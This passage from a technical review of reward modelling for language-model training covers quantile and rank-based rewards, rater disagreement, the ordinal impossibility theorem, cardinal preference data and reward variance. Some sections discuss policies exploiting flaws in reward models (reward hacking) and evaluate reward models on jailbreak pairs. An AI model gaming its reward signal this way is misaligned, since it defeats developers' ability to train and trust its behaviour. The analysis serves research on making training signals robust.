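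Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an output's Borda count is also its average quantile across raters, with each rater's quantile calculated from that rater's own preferences. In the example, 60% of raters put A at the top and 40% put it at the bottom, so its average is 0.6. B is in the middle for 60% and at the top for 40%, so its average is 0.7. A standard reward model therefore already orders outputs by their average rank across raters, before anyone converts its scores to ranks.

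Such an average ignores how much each person cares. The researchers imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the minority who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it. The reward model learns to favour answers that leave out the grant. If the hidden differences affect every output in the same random way, Bradley–Terry training orders outputs by their average value to raters. Otherwise, no method can always recover that order from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

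They also studied a real dataset, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. Half the labels mark the more helpful response and half mark the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on both gets no indication of which criterion applies. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot produce harmful content.

| Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
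|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

When developers know the criterion behind each label, they can train a separate reward model for each criterion and decide explicitly how to combine the scores.

### The same answer in different words

The order may also change when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning. A reward model learns any feature that predicts the labels, including length and formatting. If raters often chose longer answers because they were more complete, the model may reward length even when it adds nothing. Tripathi and colleagues found that a confident or flattering style can sway LLM judges too.

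The same change in score shifts an output's rank more where the reference scores are closely packed. Suppose the reference scores follow a normal distribution and a rewording lowers an output's score by 0.3 standard deviations. An output at the 50th percentile falls to the 38th, while one at the 95th falls only to the 91st. If β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the first output about 31% as often as it would have with the original wording, and the second about 68% as often.

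Ranking cancels a bias that affects all outputs equally. If every reference output and every new output uses bullet points, a bonus for bullet points doesn't change the ranks. But if the reference policy writes plain paragraphs and the new policy learns to use bullet points, a bonus of half a standard deviation moves a typical output from the 50th percentile to the 69th without any improvement in content.

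The wording of a judge's instructions also affects how often its verdicts form a cycle. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B four versions of the instructions for comparing answers. The share of sets with a cycle ranged from 2.3% to 6.7%, and accuracy from 76.8% to 85.7%. The version with the fewest cycles was also the least accurate. The researchers explain that cautious instructions lead to more ties, so fewer verdicts can form a cycle. Choosing instructions for consistency alone could therefore make a judge less accurate.

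Developers can check for instability by having a model paraphrase some outputs and seeing whether the versions get similar ranks. Averaging the scores of several paraphrases before ranking would reduce errors that vary with the wording. If the reward model consistently favours long answers, the paraphrases would need to vary in length too. Developers could also train the reward model on pairs of paraphrases labelled as equally good.

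### What can a change of scale repair?

Quantile rewards, PAR, caps on the reward and GRPO's standardisation are all monotone for a given prompt and reference set, so they change scores without reversing their order. They can remove a prompt's offset and change the gaps between outputs, for example by limiting an outlier or giving nearly equal outputs the same score.

Ranking alone gives every step the same size, even when the outputs are nearly equal. For example, Wang and colleagues' greedy method can place two outputs one step apart whether the vote between them was 4–4 or 8–0. This matters most when a small consistent bias, rather than chance, decides the order of near-ties.

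Suppose seven of eight answers are equally good, the eighth is much worse, and the reward model adds 0.01 points for every extra 100 words. With ordinary GRPO, the bad answer accounts for nearly all the variation in reward, so length hardly affects the advantages of the other seven. With evenly spaced ranks, length determines the order of those seven, just as it would if the bonus were 10 points.

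A developer can avoid this by counting two outputs as tied unless their scores differ by some minimum amount. With a minimum of 0.5 and scores of 2.0, 2.3 and 2.6, the middle output ties with both others, while the highest beats the lowest. This pattern can arise because two small differences add up to one that reaches the minimum, though *TrustJudge* (2025) counts it as an inconsistency when a judge produces it. Counting each tie as half a win gives totals of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which preserves the order. The minimum is difficult to choose, and one that is too large turns real differences into ties.

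A monotone transformation cannot correct a wrong order. Suppose one reference output in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and gets the highest score. Best-of-9 sampling will pick such an output about 0.9% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. These figures are the same for raw scores and for any transformation that still scores the exploit strictly highest.

Capping the reward reduces the damage. If all outputs above the 90th percentile get the same quantile reward, training with β = 0.1 makes the exploit at most five times as likely, instead of ten times. But the exploit still gets the maximum reward, and good outputs in the top tenth lose some of their advantage.

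Ranking the exploit lower requires information that its score doesn't contain. One source is disagreement among raters or criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single number, and judged each output by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Suppose a harmful but helpful response has an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 3, while a refusal has an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful response has the higher average, but the refusal ranks higher by 1st percentile, at about −1.7 compared with −7.

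On the jailbreak pairs, the better of the two models preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time when it used average scores and 13.4% when it used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% in both cases. The standard reward model trained on the same data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Using the 1st percentile can't detect an exploit that deceives all the raters equally, because their scores for it would not vary. It also penalises good outputs that people disagree about.

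## What does a rank leave out?

To pick the best of N outputs, a developer only needs a reward model that puts each prompt's outputs in the right order, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Training a policy takes more than the right order, because one network has to answer every prompt, and a change that improves its answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another. The developer then needs to know how much each gain or loss matters, which can't be worked out from ranks.

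### Stakes across prompts

Suppose output quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 on prompt 1, which might be a medical question, and from 49 to 51 on prompt 2, which might be a request for a synonym. The developer has to choose between policies X and Y.

| | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Rank on prompt 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Rank on prompt 2 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Average rank | 0.60 | 0.625 |
| Quality on prompt 1 | 90 | 30 |
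| Quality on prompt 2 | 49.6 | 50.9 |
| Average quality | 69.8 | 40.45 |

Y has a higher average rank than X but a much lower average quality. It scores 1.3 points higher than X on prompt 2 and 60 points lower on prompt 1. GRPO's standardisation would also favour Y, because dividing by each prompt's standard deviation makes the two ranges equally wide.

Quantile rewards also lose some average quality when a policy can improve on both prompts at once, though the loss is smaller. With quantile rewards and β = 0.1, the optimal policy is 1.3 nats from the reference policy on each prompt. Average quality rises from 50 to 90 on prompt 1 and from 50 to 50.8 on prompt 2, for an overall average of 70.4. If the policy instead moved 2.6 nats on prompt 1 and matched the reference policy on prompt 2, quality on prompt 1 would reach about 97 and the overall average would be 73.6.

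### An impossibility result

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that this problem affects every method that learns only from ordinal data. They assume that the developer has preferences over whole policies and that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- The developer can compare any two policies.
- The preferences never form a cycle.
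- If one policy is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixtures of the first and third are better than the second and others are worse.
- Mixing two policies with the same third policy, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.

The training data record only which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The theorem is that no algorithm using such data can select the best feasible policy for every possible preference and every set of feasible policies. Feasible policies are those that training could produce, given the network and the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point.

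The proof uses two policies that differ on two prompts, like X and Y. If we keep all the ranks in the table but swap the scales, so that quality runs from 49 to 51 on prompt 1 and from 0 to 100 on prompt 2, Y becomes the better policy, with an average quality of 72.3 against 40.4 for X. Every comparison between two outputs for the same prompt still comes out as before. The two situations produce identical data, however many comparisons the developer collects, so an algorithm must choose the same policy in both and be wrong in one.

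The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. If one feasible policy gives the best output to every prompt, comparisons within prompts are enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum looked for conflicts between prompts by tracking 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of these increases may be ordinary failures to generalise rather than conflicts.

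They also prove that two reward functions r and r' express the same preference over policies exactly when

r'(x,y) = a · r(x,y) + b(x)

for some positive constant a. The offset b(x) can differ between prompts, so the free offset in Bradley–Terry scores does no harm here. But the unit has to be the same for every prompt, and both quantile rewards and GRPO change it from one prompt to the next.

Bradley–Terry scores do have a common unit, the log-odds of a preference. The theorem doesn't cover this unit because it assumes that the preference determines each comparison, with no random variation between raters. Whitfill and Slocum reject the unit because log-odds measure agreement rather than importance, and because most datasets have only one vote per pair.

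### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people for the missing information. They hired five labellers to state the most they would pay to get the better of two responses rather than the worse. The payments were hypothetical. For part of the data, the labellers instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has over 25,000 judgements of responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Labellers reported that stating an amount took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response.

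The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. A full answer about data structures was worth 6.34 more than the response "#NAME?", while a slightly more formal and informative explanation of "nuclear family" was worth 0.13 more than the alternative.

Their training method, Cardinal Direct Preference Optimization (CDPO), minimises

[ β log( π(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x) ) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − w ]²

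where w is the amount a labeller would pay to get y' instead of y. A large w therefore requires a large change in the two outputs' relative probability. Whitfill and Slocum prove that training on such amounts selects the best feasible policy if the data cover every pair of responses and the amounts are accurate. The proof also assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same to the labeller.

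The researchers compared CDPO with DPO in three experiments. In the first, labellers judged two policies that differed on only three prompts. They chose between the responses to each prompt, stated an amount, and said which policy they preferred overall. CDPO favoured a policy the labeller considered at least as good as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO got 92% right and DPO 33%. Ordinal choices were therefore usually enough in this small setting. The researchers had piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, which may exaggerate CDPO's advantage.

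The second experiment treated a reward model's scores as the true quality. DPO trained only on which response scored higher, while CDPO trained on the exact difference in scores. CDPO's improvement over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's, mostly because it did better on pairs with wide gaps. This shows how useful accurate magnitudes can be, but the experiment didn't test whether people can provide them.

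The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on CardinalPrefs. The first four rows below show how often each method favoured the response the labeller preferred in held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
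| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was no better than DPO overall but did better on pairs where labellers said more was at stake. The differences were small and reported without error bars, and both methods were close to chance when all pairs counted equally. The results also depended heavily on β. At β = 0.01, CDPO favoured the preferred response in 65% of pairs and DPO in 50%, while at β = 0.25 both did so in only 34%.

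None of the three experiments isolates the effect of the amounts, because CDPO also replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. If every w were the same, CDPO would become IPO, so a comparison with IPO would be a better test.

A developer could keep ranks and multiply each prompt's quantile reward by a weight for the prompt's importance. In the two-prompt example, weights of 100 and 2 would recover the true differences in quality exactly, because quality is evenly spread on both prompts. If quality were unevenly spread, the weights would correct for differences in importance between prompts but not for the uneven spacing within them. Under GRPO, the developer would have to apply the weights after standardising, because standardising would otherwise cancel them. Weighted quantile rewards appear to be untested. The closest test is CDPO, which weights pairs of responses and doesn't use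 ranks.

### When every reference output is bad

An output that beats its whole reference set has a quantile reward of 1, even if all the references are dangerous or useless. Nor can this be detected from the raw scores of a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons, because those scores have no fixed zero.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, address this by letting raters reject every response. They set the reward of rejection to zero, so the probability of choosing output i from J outputs is

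exp(R_i) / (1 + exp(R_1) + … + exp(R_J))

A positive reward means that a rater is more likely to choose the output than to reject it, which fixes the zero point for every prompt. The earlier dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid, but Rho and Lee report that its creators left those pairs out of training.

They tested the idea with a 270-million-parameter Gemma model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier's score served as the true quality, and positive reviews counted as acceptable. They trained the reward model on 10,000 choices made by simulated raters. As N in best-of-N sampling increased from 1 to 32, the average quality of the selected outputs rose, but so did the number of unacceptable outputs that the reward model scored above zero, from 104 to 210.

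A fixed threshold of zero is not enough because a larger set of outputs is more likely to include a bad one with an overestimated score. If 5% of the outputs for a hard prompt score above zero, 81% of sets of 32 contain at least one of them. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold with the number of outputs, from 0.26 for four to 0.75 for 32. They also generate the outputs in batches and stop once one passes. With two batches of 16, false acceptances fell to 63, while average true quality on a scale from −1 to 1 fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

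The experiment is small, and its figures aren't quite consistent. The reported 88% precision and 210 false acceptances imply about 1,750 accepted outputs, but the paper describes a test set of 1,000 prompts. The experiment tests selection among finished outputs, so it doesn't show whether the threshold would help in training.

For tasks with a reliable pass–fail check, a developer can use the check to set the minimum standard and rank outputs only within each class. *RLRR* did this for mathematics, with mixed results. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) keeps the reward model's scores but limits their range within each class, so that the check determines correctness. By itself, the reward model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one only 79% of the time on average in groups containing both.

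Wang and colleagues also combine ranks with a pass–fail format check in their runs with a reasoning policy. Having the required format adds 1 to an output's reward, while beating all eight anchors adds only 0.8, so a correctly formatted output that beats no anchors gets a higher reward than a badly formatted one that beats them all.

Under GRPO, such a bonus can't stop training from reinforcing the best of eight bad answers. If all eight fail, none gets the bonus, but the highest-ranked one still has a positive advantage. To prevent this, the developer would have to skip the group or remove its positive advantages. RLRR almost entirely removes positive advantages for incorrect answers.

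### Do win counts measure margins?

Wang and colleagues argue that a good reward should be "margin aware", meaning the gap between two outputs' rewards is proportional to the gap in their quality. They claim that a count of wins has this property, because a much better output should win more comparisons.

The difference between two outputs' win counts measures only how many anchors lie between them. Suppose eight anchors have qualities of 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56 and 90, and the judge makes no mistakes.

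| Two new outputs | Gap in quality | Anchors beaten | Gap in reward (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5 and 56.5 | 7 | 0 and 7 | 0.7 |
| 57 and 89 | 32 | 7 and 7 | 0 |

The reward gap would be proportional to the quality gap only if the anchors were evenly spread.

Comparing every pair in a group preserves even less, because eight outputs with a consistent order and no ties always have win counts of 0 to 7. The gains that Wang and colleagues report are therefore not evidence of margin awareness.

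A rank can retain some information about margins if the judge's verdicts vary, because an output slightly better than an anchor wins less often than a much better one. Majority voting removes much of this information.

PAR computes rewards from a bounded function of the score gaps, so it preserves some of the difference in stakes between prompts. Suppose a reward model's scores span 5 points on prompt 1 and 0.1 points on prompt 2, in proportion to true quality. With a large reference set, the best and worst outputs differ in PAR reward by about 0.73 on prompt 1 and 0.025 on prompt 2, while their quantile rewards differ by 1 on both. PAR would therefore favour X over Y in the earlier example. Fu and colleagues tested PAR's effect on stability and win rates, but not on conflicts between prompts. GRPO would largely undo this advantage by rescaling each prompt's rewards.

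### Why accuracy doesn't determine learning speed

A reward model can rank outputs perfectly and still train a policy slowly. Razin and colleagues attribute this to low reward variance, which means that the model's scores for the policy's own outputs to a prompt differ little. If the scores are almost equal, the gradient is small and the policy barely changes. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long.

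Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the same reward model can work well for training one policy and poorly for training another. It may clearly separate outputs that the first policy often produces but give similar scores to everything the second produces.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the ArmoRM reward model as the true reward and trained five reward models to imitate its preferences. The training sets contained different shares of outputs from the initial policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers made a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between outputs' true rewards without changing the order of the outputs. The table shows the variance and accuracy of four of the rewards on the initial policy's outputs, after the researchers put all the rewards on a common scale.

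| Reward | Variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward with smaller gaps improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, some imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's outputs correlated at −0.28. These correlations come from only six models, one of which was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

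The reward model's accuracy mattered more as training continued. With imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true quality with less KL divergence from the initial policy.

These results partly support using ranks. Shrinking the gaps between rewards without changing their order leaves every quantile reward the same, and without ties the variance of the quantile rewards under the reference policy is always 1/12. Ranking should therefore prevent this kind of slow learning, though Razin and colleagues didn't test it. Their main experiments used a training method that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt.

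Quantile rewards have the same variance on every prompt, which is a drawback when some prompts matter more than others. In the two-prompt example, the variance of true quality is about 833 on prompt 1 and 0.33 on prompt 2. Training on true quality would concentrate on prompt 1, whereas quantile rewards give the policy an equal incentive to improve on both.

### Can people report magnitudes reliably?

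A common objection to collecting cardinal data is that people's answers are too noisy. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set, and the paper doesn't say whether they were agreeing on the preferred response or the amount. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that the amounts people state don't differ greatly from what they pay with real money. If everyone overstated by the same factor, dividing by the standard deviation would remove the error.

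Developers could instead ask raters how strongly they prefer one output to another. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on these labels so that a stronger preference produces a larger score gap. Whitfill and Slocum object that the levels of a rating scale aren't amounts, since level 5 needn't mean five times as much as level 1.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by ranking comparisons by strength of preference. If a rater strongly prefers A to B but only slightly prefers C to D, the reward model learns that the gap between A and B should be larger than the gap between C and D. Comparisons are ranked within groups, such as one rater's judgements, so it doesn't matter if one person says "strongly" more readily than another.

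Under reasonable assumptions, a complete ranking of the differences in value between outputs determines the values themselves, up to a choice of zero and unit. Ordinal data are therefore enough to recover magnitudes if they rank improvements as well as outputs. Whitfill and Slocum's theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it is consistent with this result.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four human judgements per pair, using 30 training runs for each method. Labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, but the gain was not statistically significant. Agreement among the four raters improved accuracy by 3.0 points. The time raters took to answer performed poorly, perhaps because they also had to fill in other labels.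 The researchers didn't train a language model with the resulting rewards. In smaller robot-control and driving simulations, the policies generally improved, but often by less than the margin of error.

Agreement is the most useful signal but the least suited to comparing stakes. Stated amounts reflect stakes more directly, and they may not need to be precise. In the two-prompt example, policy X comes out ahead as long as prompt 1 has at least 1.09 times the weight of prompt 2. The true ratio is 50, so even a very rough estimate of importance would lead to the right choice there.
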